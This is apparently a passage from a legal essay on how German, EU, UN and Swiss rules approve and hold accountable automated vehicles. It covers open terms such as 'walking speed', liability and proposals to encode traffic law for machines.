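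The KBA examines most of the file itself or commissions a technical service (a testing organisation such as a TÜV) to do so. Testing must include drives in real traffic, supplemented by simulations and manoeuvres on a test track. The testers must check every requirement relevant to the operating area at least in simulation, and every dangerous scenario in the safety concept with at least three sets of parameters.

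The KBA selects the test scenarios based on the manufacturer's own catalogue. The manufacturer has to show with empirical data that its test cases cover enough, and the KBA can ask for more information. Still, the tests may leave out situations the manufacturer did not anticipate, such as an encounter with a fox.

A vehicle can also pass a test without complying with the StVO. The criteria allow it to leave its lane to get round an obstacle, and they don't mention solid lines. In another test, a slower car cuts in ahead, and the vehicle must avoid a collision if the time to impact at that moment is at least *v*/(2*a*) + *r* + *τ*/2, where *v* is the difference in speed, *a* the braking deceleration (6 m/s²), *r* the reaction time (0.1 seconds) and *τ* the time the brakes need to reach full force (0.3 seconds). For a difference of 50 km/h, this comes to 1.41 seconds, or just under 20 metres.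 At that limit the vehicle must brake harder than the developer's 5 m/s². § 4(1) allows this, since avoiding a collision is a compelling reason, but the criterion takes no account of the car behind.

The KBA's permit does not cover any particular street, so the keeper must define an operating area and apply for its approval. The application goes to the authority responsible under state law or, for federal trunk roads, to a federal company. That authority must find that the vehicle can manage the driving task there by itself and that the roads suit it. It consults the municipality and may begin by temporarily banning the carriage of passengers. It has no express power to revise the developer's figure for walking speed, but it looks at the actual streets. Kizilirmak notes that a commercial robotaxi service also needs a permit under passenger transport law.

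### The EU and UN rules

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) has a shorter requirement, that the driving system "shall comply with traffic rules of the country of operation". The manufacturer documents how it verified this. The approval authority or its technical service then assesses the safety concept, audits the company's safety management, makes spot checks and tests the most relevant scenarios. Any member state's authority can grant EU approval, so officials in Madrid, who are unlikely to know the fox judgment, may have to decide whether a vehicle handles § 4(1) StVO properly.

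Where there are no more specific traffic rules, the EU regulation sets its own figures. For a vehicle turning across oncoming traffic, it assumes that the driver with priority reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at no more than 3 m/s². On these assumptions, that driver must be at least 3.8 seconds away to be able to stop at 50 km/h, and 2.9 seconds away at 30 km/h. The German ordinance (AFGBV) requires three seconds at any speed. A vehicle that turns 3.4 seconds ahead of an oncoming car travelling at 50 km/h could therefore satisfy the AFGBV but fail the EU criterion.

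*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March but did not change the clause on traffic rules. It begins to lift the limit of 1,500 registrations per type per year, but only for cars that park themselves. The European Commission has also published a report interpreting some of the newer parts of the 2022 regulation, according to CCAM's *Interpretation of EU Regulation on the Type Approval of Automated Driving Systems*.

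The new UN Regulation No. 185 will apply more widely. It sets common safety requirements and a shared method for validating automated vehicles, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). It relies less on pass-or-fail tests than on the company's safety management, monitoring in service and a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough), according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). The reports also describe a proposal to count animals as road users. The experts noted that the draft already dealt with animal behaviour, and some asked whether vehicles would have to respond to insects. They postponed the matter.

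The regulation cannot take effect before the end of January 2027, because the United Nations (2026) notified the parties on 30 July and they have six months to object under the procedure described by the European Commission (2025). Guidance on how to apply it is still in draft. A British proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would have manufacturers explain how they apply the standard of a competent and careful driver and allow for national differences. That would at least let a manufacturer explain its reading of an open German term. The motoring federation's advocacy director called the rules a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology in FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026).

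### A driving test for a robotaxi

On 9 June 2026 the TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, demonstrated a driving examination for Level 4 vehicles in Berlin. It used EDGAR, a research vehicle of the Technical University of Munich, to simulate the kind of drive that could precede approval of an operating area. The motoring magazine AUTO BILD covered the event in *So macht ein Robotaxi den Führerschein* (2026). The AFGBV would allow such an examination, because the authority for the operating area may commission a technical service to assess whether the area is suitable.

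An examiner on the road can notice things that are easy to miss in a file, such as a speed limit sign behind a tree or a junction where the vehicle waits far too long. One examination also covers more than a person's driving test does, since every vehicle with the same software and sensors should drive in much the same way.

In a human driving test, the examiner infers from a few situations how the learner would handle others, and this inference is less reliable for software. An examiner who sees a learner stop for one child assumes that the learner would also stop for a child in a costume, but software may stop for the first child and not the second. The hardest provisions also seldom come up in an hour's drive. The examiner can stage an encounter with a police officer, but this tests only the gestures that the actor makes.

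An hour is short even for common rules. The table assumes that violations occur at random and that a fleet of 1,000 vehicles drives ten hours a day.

| Average time between violations | Chance of a faultless one-hour test | Violations per day in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 37% | 10,000 |
| 10 hours | 90% | 1,000 |
| 100 hours | 99% | 100 |
| 1,000 hours | 99.9% | 10 |

A test drive can identify a very poor vehicle but can hardly distinguish a good one from a mediocre one. The problem is much worse for fatal accidents. The EU regulation mentions one death per ten million hours of operation as a possible acceptance criterion. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a system meets this criterion would require the fleet to drive about 30 million hours without a death, which would take more than eight years. Authorities therefore have to rely largely on documents, simulation and reports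 from vehicles already in service.

The examiner can easily see a fixed legal choice, because a vehicle programmed to drive at 10 km/h through a traffic-calmed street will do so on every test. But courts disagree on whether that speed is allowed, so whether the vehicle passes depends on which court the examiner agrees with.

### Permits that rule out all danger

In their 2025 review, Nolte and colleagues found that safety is treated as a risk low enough to accept throughout the UN and EU rules and in the British act. The AFGBV mixes this relative idea with an absolute one, the absence of any risk. Under § 4(1), the KBA grants a permit only if operating the vehicle neither impairs the safety and ease of traffic nor endangers life and limb. Under § 6(1), it must revoke the permit if it cannot rule out such a danger. Nolte and colleagues argue that, read literally, these provisions prohibit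 automated vehicles altogether, because some risk always remains in open traffic.

The amendment of May 2026 kept these sentences. It also kept the duty to remove a vehicle at once if its minimal risk condition endangers traffic, a duty Bitkom had wanted the authorities to interpret more generously.

A lawyer would probably read them less literally. § 1(2) StVO also forbids endangering others, and nobody reads it as a ban on driving. "Danger" in German law usually means more than the ordinary risk of traffic, and the KBA has to act proportionately. That makes the ordinance workable, but a manufacturer still depends on the KBA to apply it sensibly, especially as the wording of § 6(1) gives the KBA no discretion.

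Nolte and colleagues also point out that, on a literal reading of § 1e StVG, a vehicle could lose its permit with its first traffic violation, because the provision requires it to be able to comply with traffic rules. Whether this is right depends on the cause of the violation. A vehicle that overlooks one faded sign in a thousand may still be able to comply, but one set to drive at 10 km/h on streets where the law requires 7 breaks the rule every time it enters one, and a single recording can prove it. A deliberate choice about how to apply a rule is therefore a greater threat to the permit than an occasional perception error, even if the developer has carefully documented the reasons for it.

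The review also found a technical error. A manufacturer that lets its vehicle pull out with less than three seconds to spare has to justify this by the state of the art, and the ordinance accepts compliance with the standard ISO 26262 as sufficient. That standard covers failures of electrical and electronic systems, not a vehicle that works as designed but pulls out too early, which is the subject of ISO 21448. The review recommends that regulators remove the contradictions and choose wording that encourages developers to record the reasons for their trade-offs.

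### A violation without an offender

Suppose a driverless taxi with a valid permit brakes hard for a fox and the car behind runs into it. The police could fine a human driver for braking like this. § 49 StVO provides for fines against anyone who intentionally or negligently breaks the traffic code, but nobody was driving the taxi.

The AFGBV's own list of offences, in § 17, covers operating a vehicle without a permit or outside its approved area, withholding documents and activating a driving function without approval. It does not include breaking a traffic rule. Under this ordinance, an operator can therefore be fined if its taxi obeys every traffic rule but drives outside the approved area, but not if the taxi runs a red light inside it.

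The people behind the machine are hard to penalise in other ways. The technical supervisor saw nothing until the taxi had stopped, and § 17 does not list breaches of her duties either. The authorities can fine a company under the Administrative Offences Act (§§ 30 and 130 OWiG), but this generally requires an offence by someone in a leading position, such as a failure to supervise. That might apply to an operator that ignored repeated reports of red-light violations, but hardly to one whose taxi stopped for a fox. If somebody dies or is injured, prosecutors can investigate anyone whose negligence contributed, including engineers. At Level 3 the user remains the driver, but she is not negligent if she was reading in a way § 1b permits.

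This gap may matter less than it seems, because fines are meant to make drivers more careful and a fine doesn't change how software drives. The KBA can also attach new conditions to a permit, suspend it or revoke it, and any of these would hurt an operator more than a fine. But these measures concern the vehicle type and suit repeated or serious failures, so there is often no sanction when a vehicle runs a single red light and harms nobody.

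The authorities may not learn of a violation. Under the AFGBV, only the KBA and the competent authority may use the stored driving data, and only to check the permit and the duties that go with it. The EU regulation requires the vehicle to keep a record of intentionally crossing a lane marking only if an emergency manoeuvre, a collision or a similar event follows within 30 seconds, so an automated taxi that crosses a solid line without incident need not store a record of it.

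California sends notice of violations to the manufacturer instead. In September 2025 police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn and found nobody to ticket. Under Assembly Bill 1777, which took effect in July 2026, an officer can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must report it to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. These notices give the department a record of individual violations to consider when it reviews the company's permit, though they are not themselves fines. The AFGBV has no comparable notice.

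### Who pays, and whether a mistaken reading is a defect

Injured people can hold someone responsible more easily than the police can. The keeper is liable for harm caused by operating a vehicle even if nobody was at fault (§ 7 StVG), and for automated driving the StVG doubles the usual liability caps, to €10 million for deaths and injuries and €2 million for property damage. The keeper's insurance must also cover the technical supervisor, who is liable only for her own fault, for instance if she releases a manoeuvre without checking the images.

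In a collision between two vehicles, the taxi's keeper would presumably bear part of its own loss, as the driver in the fox case did, and would then ask whether the manufacturer should pay.

Liability under the Product Liability Act depends on the safety that people may reasonably expect, so the manufacturer's good faith is no defence. Official approval does not settle the matter either. Under the EU regulation, the manufacturer remains responsible for the system's safety after approval. The act excuses a defect that results from following a binding legal requirement, but an open term such as "walking speed" does not require a particular figure.

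Suppose a manufacturer interpreted walking speed as 10 km/h, a figure several courts have accepted. A child runs out one metre ahead of the vehicle, which needs 1.3 metres to stop at 10 km/h. The court hearing the case considers 7 km/h the maximum, and at that speed the vehicle would have stopped in 0.8 metres.

The manufacturer can argue that other courts considered its reading lawful and that nobody can expect it to anticipate the one that disagrees when designing a product. The family will reply that the stricter figure was known, satisfied all the courts and would have delayed passengers by only 15 seconds per 100 metres. The family has the better argument, because a defensible reading may show that the manufacturer was not careless, but it doesn't make the vehicle as safe as it could easily have been.

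Hard braking is different, because being more cautious about what is ahead endangers the people behind. If the manufacturer weighed these risks sensibly and a court later draws the line elsewhere, it would be harsh to call the design defective. In that case, a violation of the StVO is evidence about safety but does not by itself prove a defect.

The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 will soon weaken manufacturers' legal position. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. It presumes a defect if the product violates a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A claimant could argue that § 1e StVG imposes such a requirement by demanding that vehicles be able to comply with traffic rules, and that a vehicle built on a mistaken reading of those rules doesn't meet it. The manufacturer could rebut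 the presumption, but it would have to explain its reading in court.

Nolte and colleagues see a gap at an earlier stage. Developers can ask the authorities what an unclear requirement means, but they may not be able to rely on the answer until a court has confirmed it. No German court seems to have ruled yet on a traffic violation that an automated vehicle committed by itself. There have been few occasions for such a ruling, because hardly any Level 3 cars are in use and trials of autonomous vehicles under a testing permit require a technical supervisor on site.

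### When a court changes the meaning

When a German court interprets a provision, it officially finds what the provision has always meant rather than making new law. If the Federal Court of Justice decided that walking speed means at most 5 km/h, every vehicle set to 7 km/h would be breaking the rule and would have been since its first journey, even though 7 km/h had seemed the cautious choice.

Changing the figure takes a minute, but the operator may not use the new one straight away. § 4(5) AFGBV requires the KBA's consent before anyone uses a modified vehicle, and this presumably includes a change of software. If an unapproved change takes the vehicle outside the conditions of its permit, the KBA must revoke the permit. Until the KBA consents, the operator breaks the traffic code if it uses the old software and may breach the permit if it uses the new software. It can avoid both by keeping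 its vehicles out of traffic-calmed streets in the meantime. Avoiding certain streets would not help if the ruling concerned braking for animals, because animals turn up on every road.

The EU regulation makes the manufacturer mainly responsible for keeping the system compliant throughout its life and requires it to have processes for doing so. The system must support software updates, and each recorded event must identify the software version in use, so a court could later establish which interpretation of the traffic rules the vehicle was following. Under the new directive, a manufacturer that still controls the software can be liable for failing to supply an update needed for safety, even if the vehicle was safe when sold.

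It is less clear which rulings should lead to an update. Even the up-to-date database of case law that Steege discusses would not settle this where courts disagree, as they do about walking speed. Storing a different figure for each court district would be easy to program but rather absurd. A more sensible policy would be to adopt a stricter ruling quickly if the only drawback is a small delay, and to wait for a higher court if more caution towards one person would increase the danger to another.

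One possible reply to Steege is that a fleet can keep up with new rulings more easily than human drivers can, since one update applies a ruling to every vehicle. But a manufacturer has less reason to expect leniency than a motorist who misunderstands an obscure rule, because it has a legal department and its mistake affects thousands of vehicles at once.

Steege's charge that manufacturers become substitute legislators also carries weight for autonomous vehicles. A company that defines walking speed as 7 km/h decides in advance for an unlimited number of cases, as a legislator does, and its decision affects people who never bought its product. Unlike a company, however, parliament debates its rules in public and publishes them.

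Manufacturers can answer that they bind only their own vehicles, much as a haulage company binds only its own drivers when it tells them how to behave at level crossings. They also have to settle on some interpretation, since a vehicle can't enter a street limited to walking speed without a figure for that speed. And unlike a legislator, they can be corrected by the KBA and by any court that hears a case.

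The last of these answers is the strongest in law but weaker in practice, because the KBA works largely from the manufacturer's documents and a court sees only the cases that go wrong. The ordinance gives the KBA a right to inspect software and algorithms during market surveillance, which would allow it to compare how different companies have interpreted the same open term. Municipalities have a say in where the vehicles drive, but not in how they drive. The ordinance doesn't require anyone to tell the residents of a traffic-calmed street what speed the manufacturer has chosen as "walking speed" there.

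## Changing the traffic code for machines

If the StVO stated the speed limit for traffic-calmed streets in figures, residents would know how fast a driverless taxi may pass their doors. The code is an ordinance, so the federal government could add a figure without an act of parliament, but it would need the Bundesrat's consent. It could also change the code in other ways. The table shows five possible changes, each applied to one provision, with new wordings that are only illustrations.

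| Change | Rule today | Possible new wording |
|---|---|---|
| Put in a number | Sign 325.1: vehicles must keep to walking speed | "Vehicles must not exceed 7 km/h." |
| Define the term by criteria | § 4(1): no hard braking without a compelling reason | Adds: "A reason is compelling if, as far as a careful driver or a competent system could tell at the time, braking protects a person or prevents more damage than it is expected to cause." |
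| Remove the human driver | § 9(5): a driver who reverses must rule out danger to others and, if necessary, have someone give directions | "A vehicle may reverse only if this endangers nobody. Unless the driver or the driving system can observe the whole area behind it, a person outside must give directions." |
| Publish a machine-readable version | § 5(4): leave at least 1.5 metres when overtaking a cyclist in a built-up area | The same sentence, plus an official data record: manoeuvre, overtaking; other road user, cyclist; area, built-up; minimum gap, 1.5 m |
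| Write a separate code | § 4(1): keep a gap that is normally large enough to stop if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly | Unchanged for people. For automated vehicles: "The gap must be at least the distance the vehicle covers in 1.8 seconds." |

### Numbers and criteria

Replacing "walking speed" with a limit of 7 km/h would end the disagreement among the courts and spare manufacturers from having to choose a figure. But walking speed also triggers the duty to form an emergency corridor, so the legislature would need a separate figure for each provision, perhaps 7 km/h for the limits and 15 km/h for the corridor.

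Numerical limits work less well where the right value depends on the circumstances. Suppose the code defined hard braking as deceleration above 5 m/s². On ice a car can manage perhaps 1.5 m/s², so the ban on hard braking would have no effect on the surface where the driver behind has the most trouble stopping. The legislator could set separate values for dry, wet and icy roads, but then every driver and vehicle would have to determine which value applies.

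The draft for § 4(1) contains no number, but it settles two points that developers now have to guess at. It requires comparing the harm on both sides, as the court did in the fox case, and judging the decision by what the vehicle could have recognised at the time. An emergency stop for a plastic bag would therefore be lawful if a competent system would have made the same mistake.

Small differences in the wording of such criteria affect how software applies them more than how a judge does. Suppose one emergency stop in ten causes a rear-end collision, and each collision costs €10,000. The damage that braking is "expected to cause" is then €1,000, so the vehicle may brake hard for a crate that would do €2,000 of damage. If the drafters had written "more damage than a rear-end collision would cause", the vehicle could not brake hard and would have to hit the crate or avoid it some other way.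 A court would probably read both versions as a rough comparison of values, whereas software would apply them exactly as written. Schmid and colleagues ask for legislation suited to automated interpretation, and its drafters would therefore need to test their wording on numerical examples.

### What the law loses when a term is no longer open

Steege treats delegation, flexibility and reference to outside standards as separate functions of general clauses, the broadest kind of open provision. Each function works differently when a machine has to apply the clause.

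When legislators use an open-ended word in a traffic rule, they normally mean to let the courts decide how it applies. When the rule is applied to automated vehicles, much of that discretion passes to a private company.

The meaning of a flexible term can change without an amendment, for instance if drivers begin to approach pedestrian crossings more slowly. Automated vehicles adapt only when someone changes their software, so the legislator gives up less flexibility by setting a fixed number for machines than for people.

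An open term can also refer to standards outside the statute, such as technical norms or the ordinary habits of careful people. Developers can easily use a written norm. They can also measure habits, but their recordings will include bad habits as well as careful ones.

Open terms allow courts to be fair in individual cases. Today a court can accept 9 km/h as walking speed on an empty residential street at three in the morning, but under a fixed limit of 7 km/h the driver would have committed an offence. Software doesn't need this leniency, because it can easily hold 7 km/h. But open terms also protect people outside the vehicle. If the code listed the compelling reasons for hard braking and left out prams, a vehicle that kept strictly to the list might drive into one without knowing whether there was a baby inside.

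There is a strong case for defining walking speed as a number. The courts already interpret it in kilometres per hour and disagree only about the figure, so leaving the term open has little benefit, while designers risk getting the speed wrong in every residential street. An open term is far more useful for "compelling reason", where legislators should probably go no further than setting criteria.

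### Rewriting duties that need a person

Bitkom, which lobbies for the digital industry, asked in February 2026 for a review of StVO provisions that address a human driver or require interaction with other people. It named the rules on giving directions when reversing, warning triangles, child seats, securing loads and what to do after an accident. It argued that without changes, manufacturers, operators and keepers have to fill the gaps with their own interpretations.

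The association has an interest in lighter duties for its members, but on this point the industry is asking for less freedom. The association's complaint is close to Steege's concern about manufacturers acting as substitute legislators.

Rewording alone solves the problem for only some of these rules. The legislator can add the driving system to § 9(5) alongside the driver, because sensors can do what the rule requires. Rewording is not enough for § 15, because a driverless taxi cannot put out a warning triangle. The legislator would have to accept another kind of warning, such as a light on the roof, or require the operator to send someone.

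The legislature has to decide who is responsible for child seats in driverless taxis. A taxi driver can see a four-year-old sitting on an adult's lap and refuse to set off. Without a driver, the duty could fall on the adult or on the operator, which would have to carry seats and check by camera that passengers use them. Making the operator responsible would protect more children, but it would also mean filming families.

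Bitkom points out that no specific provision treats the driving system or the technical supervisor as equivalent to a human driver. A general clause doing so would be short, but the system cannot owe a duty, and the supervisor would become responsible for braking that she never saw. It would be better to make the keeper responsible for each duty that needs a person.

Bitkom also proposes that the law allow a company, and not only a natural person, to act as technical supervisor, like the operator of a vehicle with no "user in charge" in the United Kingdom. This would help because a company can have one employee watching the screens and another on the road with a warning triangle. An injured person would also know whom to approach without first finding out who was on duty.

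### Sending the rules to the vehicle

The German and Austrian transport ministries and the Swiss roads office commissioned a joint study of how to deliver traffic law to vehicles in digital form. In *lex2vehicle*, Grundei, Schönböck and colleagues (2022) note that people and automated vehicles will share the roads for a long time. They conclude that the rules need to be translated into code and the law itself adapted to automated driving. The team combined software and engineering firms with lawyers from Vienna, and consulted a German and a Swiss lawyer. These four lawyers also wrote the 2021 article on whether automated vehicles may break the law.

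The study covers the general rules in the traffic code and local orders, such as a speed limit on one street. It uses manoeuvres to connect the law with the driving software. A rule about overtaking, for instance, would be linked to the manoeuvre "overtaking", so the software could look up what applies before the vehicle pulls out. The team plans a special-purpose programming language for the rules and an interpreter in the vehicle to read them. Local orders would go into a separate layer of a digital map that records where and when each one applies.

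Suppose a town orders a limit of 30 km/h beside a building site from Monday to Friday. Today an official signs the order and workers put up a sign. Under the proposal, the authority would also publish a digital record with the place, the dates and the limit. The vehicle would receive the record through its map or by short-range radio, and its interpreter would set the maximum speed to 30 km/h. This would work even if a parked lorry hid the sign.

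But on Saturday the record may have expired while the 30 sign is still up because the workers forgot to remove it. If the record takes priority for machines, the taxi may drive at 50 while everyone else must keep to 30. If the sign takes priority, the vehicle still has to find and read it, and the record is only a backup. Giving the sign priority is less elegant but safer as long as people are driving on the same street, because everyone follows the same limit. A vehicle could also obey the lower of the two speeds.

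Grundei and colleagues also propose an "AD_StVO", a traffic code for automated driving in both text and digital form. The three countries would harmonise parts of it. They all base their traffic rules on the Vienna Convention, but the rules still differ considerably, while the technical standards for vehicles are largely international. With a shared code, a vehicle might not have to change how it handles situations such as braking for a fox when it crosses the Swiss border.

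The team illustrated the encoding with one example scenario, which is weak evidence that the remaining provisions would fit the same scheme. The team also held two series of workshops with stakeholders and designed a procedure for testing vehicles against the formal rules. The procedure involves approving the conditions a system may drive in, compiling a catalogue of scenarios and checking the driving function.

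The study recommends a ten-year programme, which would run until about 2032. The next steps are a more detailed specification with manufacturers, a multinational project, and common standards. Meanwhile, each country could publish its binding local orders digitally as information for drivers and vehicles. This is the easiest part to adopt because a local order usually contains a place, a time and a number, and applying it doesn't require interpreting vague terms such as "consideration".

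The general rules are harder to formalize, since a formal version has to be unambiguous. If the state published "moderate speed" as a label without a value, developers would still have to choose the value themselves. If it supplied a value, it would be making that choice for them. That is an argument for the proposal, because a ministry, unlike a manufacturer, has to answer for its choice in public.

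Publishing one official version has a drawback. Grundei and colleagues want it to serve as the basis for both driving and testing, so an error in it would affect the vehicle and the test alike. If the official rule defined "near a crossing" too narrowly, every vehicle could drive past the same pedestrian and still pass the test.

Each amendment would also require software changes across whole fleets. Bitkom wants the authorities to classify software changes by how much they matter for approval, so that not every update needs the KBA's consent. Skipping consent seems reasonable for an update that only copies an official figure into the vehicle, but it would be riskier for one that changes how the vehicle recognises pedestrians.

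### A second code beside the first

Steege sees a growing role for formalisation alongside changes to existing laws. He tries it out on police directions, hard braking and traffic signs, including stop and speed limit signs. In his view, formalising the law raises questions, including whether law for people and law for machines can exist side by side.

Steege also considers other routes to lawful driving. Engineers could make vehicles technically unable to break the law. This is plausible for speed limits but not for the rule against braking without a compelling reason, because the vehicle would first have to determine which reasons are compelling. The vehicle could hand control to a person, but that takes too long in an emergency. It could also learn lawful behaviour from data, but its interpretation of the law would then be hard to inspect. Steege even discusses banning conventional vehicles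 to avoid the problems of mixed traffic. Pedestrians and cyclists would still need to predict what automated vehicles will do, however.

A separate code for automated vehicles could specify decelerations and sensor ranges that would be useless to a learner driver, and the ordinary code could stay short. The main argument against it is that people would have trouble predicting what the vehicles around them will do if they don't know the rules those vehicles follow.

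Level 3 vehicles pose a further difficulty because they would switch from the machine code to the human code whenever the driver takes over. Suppose the machine code allowed a gap based on a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, which is about 8 metres at 100 km/h. A driver with a reaction time of one second needs about 28 metres, so on taking over she would be breaking the human code through no fault of her own. For vehicles that hand over to people, a machine code can therefore be stricter than the human code but hardly more lenient, unless it also requires the vehicle to widen the gap before handing over.

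If the traffic code set strict rules for machines, courts might soon expect the same of people. Numbers in traffic law tend to be applied beyond their original purpose. The motorway speed of 130 km/h, for example, is non-binding but became a test of whether an accident was unavoidable. If the law barred machines from braking harder than 5 m/s² without a compelling reason, an expert witness would probably mention that figure in the next case where a human driver had braked for a fox. New cars in the EU must carry a recorder that stores speed and braking around a crash, so the court could often make the comparison.

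Whether a number set for machines should also apply to human drivers depends on where the number comes from. A limit of 7 km/h protects children in the street, and a child's injuries are the same whoever or whatever is driving, so a higher limit for people would be hard to justify. A following distance calculated from software's reaction time, however, doesn't show what a person can manage. Human drivers might also benefit from a number set for machines. If the traffic code for machines allowed 10 km/h in residential streets, a motorist accused of driving at 10 would certainly cite it.

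The legislator could add that the figures for machines do not affect the rules for people. That would bind a judge interpreting the StVO. It would be less effective in a negligence dispute, where the parties argue about what was possible and careful, and a published number is convenient evidence. A legislator who sets a number for machines should therefore choose one it would accept for people, or state clearly that the number is based on a machine's abilities.

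### Switzerland keeps the terms open

Switzerland has chosen none of these changes. Its ordinance on automated driving, the Schweizerischer Bundesrat's *Verordnung über das automatisierte Fahren* (2024), was adopted in December 2024 and took effect in March 2025. It requires an active system to comply with all traffic rules relevant to the driving task. The word "all" leaves little room for the narrow reading that German lawyers debate under § 1a StVG.

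UVEK's *Verordnung über das automatisierte Fahren* (2024), the federal transport department's official explanations, limits the duty to rules whose observance the system can influence. This excludes, for example, securing a load and obtaining permits for exceptional transports. These exclusions are sensible, but the criterion could invite the argument, familiar from Germany, that a car without a microphone need not respond to sirens. The better answer is that it must respond, because the rule concerns driving and the manufacturer chose the equipment.

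The ordinance is clearer than German law about later changes to the rules. The system must comply throughout its service life, and UVEK explains that it must be able to learn new traffic rules, signals and road markings. Manufacturers need a valid certificate for their software update management for as long as they support the system. If the certificate lapses, nobody may use the system until the manufacturer shows that a new update management system, or another manufacturer's, covers it. If a manufacturer goes bankrupt, Swiss owners may therefore have to drive their cars themselves.

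The ordinance repeats the open terms, requiring the vehicle to drive at an "appropriate" speed, keep an "appropriate" distance and adapt to traffic in an "appropriate" and safety-oriented way. According to UVEK, the requirements deliberately contain no measurable quantities. UVEK also declined to specify how many seconds' notice a system must give before a human has to intervene, on the grounds that a driver at the wheel and an operator looking after several vehicles need different amounts of time, and that any figure would favour some technologies over others.

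UVEK gives guidance on how to read the open rules instead of setting numbers. Traffic rules are meant to keep traffic safe and flowing, and they assume reasonable human behaviour. Where a rule leaves room for interpretation, the expectations of other road users therefore count as well as the system's technical capabilities. This probably rules out the 8-metre gap on the motorway, since no driver expects a car that close behind her at 100 km/h. The guidance does not justify speeding to keep up with traffic, because the ordinance separately requires compliance with speed limits.

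This is closer to human-like driving than to an outcome-oriented reading. A designer can use it to rule out extreme choices, but it won't help her choose between 40 and 50 metres.

The authorities can enforce the guidance to some extent. Switzerland may suspend its recognition of a foreign type approval if repeated unusual manoeuvres seriously obstruct traffic, even if nobody gets hurt. For driverless vehicles, the federal roads office can also demand access to software, relevant training data and the definitions of test scenarios, which it could use to find out how a manufacturer has interpreted "appropriate".

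The ordinance does not oblige road owners to adapt their roads to a particular system. A town can leave its signs as they are, and the manufacturer has to deal with them. This approach is very different from the digital orders of *lex2vehicle*, although the Swiss roads office helped to commission that study.

UVEK expects to revise the ordinance soon and to begin a further change to the statute around the early 2030s. The government has postponed special rules for small delivery robots, partly because it is unclear which surfaces they should use. The traffic code divides road users into vehicles and pedestrians and has no obvious place for these robots, so the legislator will have to make new rules for them.

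### German reform in 2026

The Bundestag's research service wrote in 2026 that Germany is an international pioneer in legislating for automated and autonomous driving. Bitkom complained the same year that the country is stuck between trials and regular operation while others move faster. Both claims can be right, because Germany passed its statutes early but has few vehicles that use them.

The German reforms of 2026 have so far mainly concerned terminology and permits. The federal government's January bill would change the StVG's term for Level 3 driving. The AFGBV, the ordinance on autonomous vehicles, changed in May. In February, Bitkom had proposed replacing the ordinance's ban on endangering life and limb, in § 4(1), with the international standard, the absence of unreasonable risk. It also supported a proposed change to the rules on testing permits, and wanted the KBA to be able to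 approve all the technology in a test vehicle in a single procedure.

The StVO will change too, on 1 March 2027, under an ordinance of 30 January 2026. Bitkom published its list of driver-related provisions weeks after that ordinance and still called for a review, so the new version presumably leaves those provisions largely unchanged. No German counterpart to the "AD_StVO" seems to be in preparation. For now, developers who want an official figure for walking speed have to wait for a court to set one.
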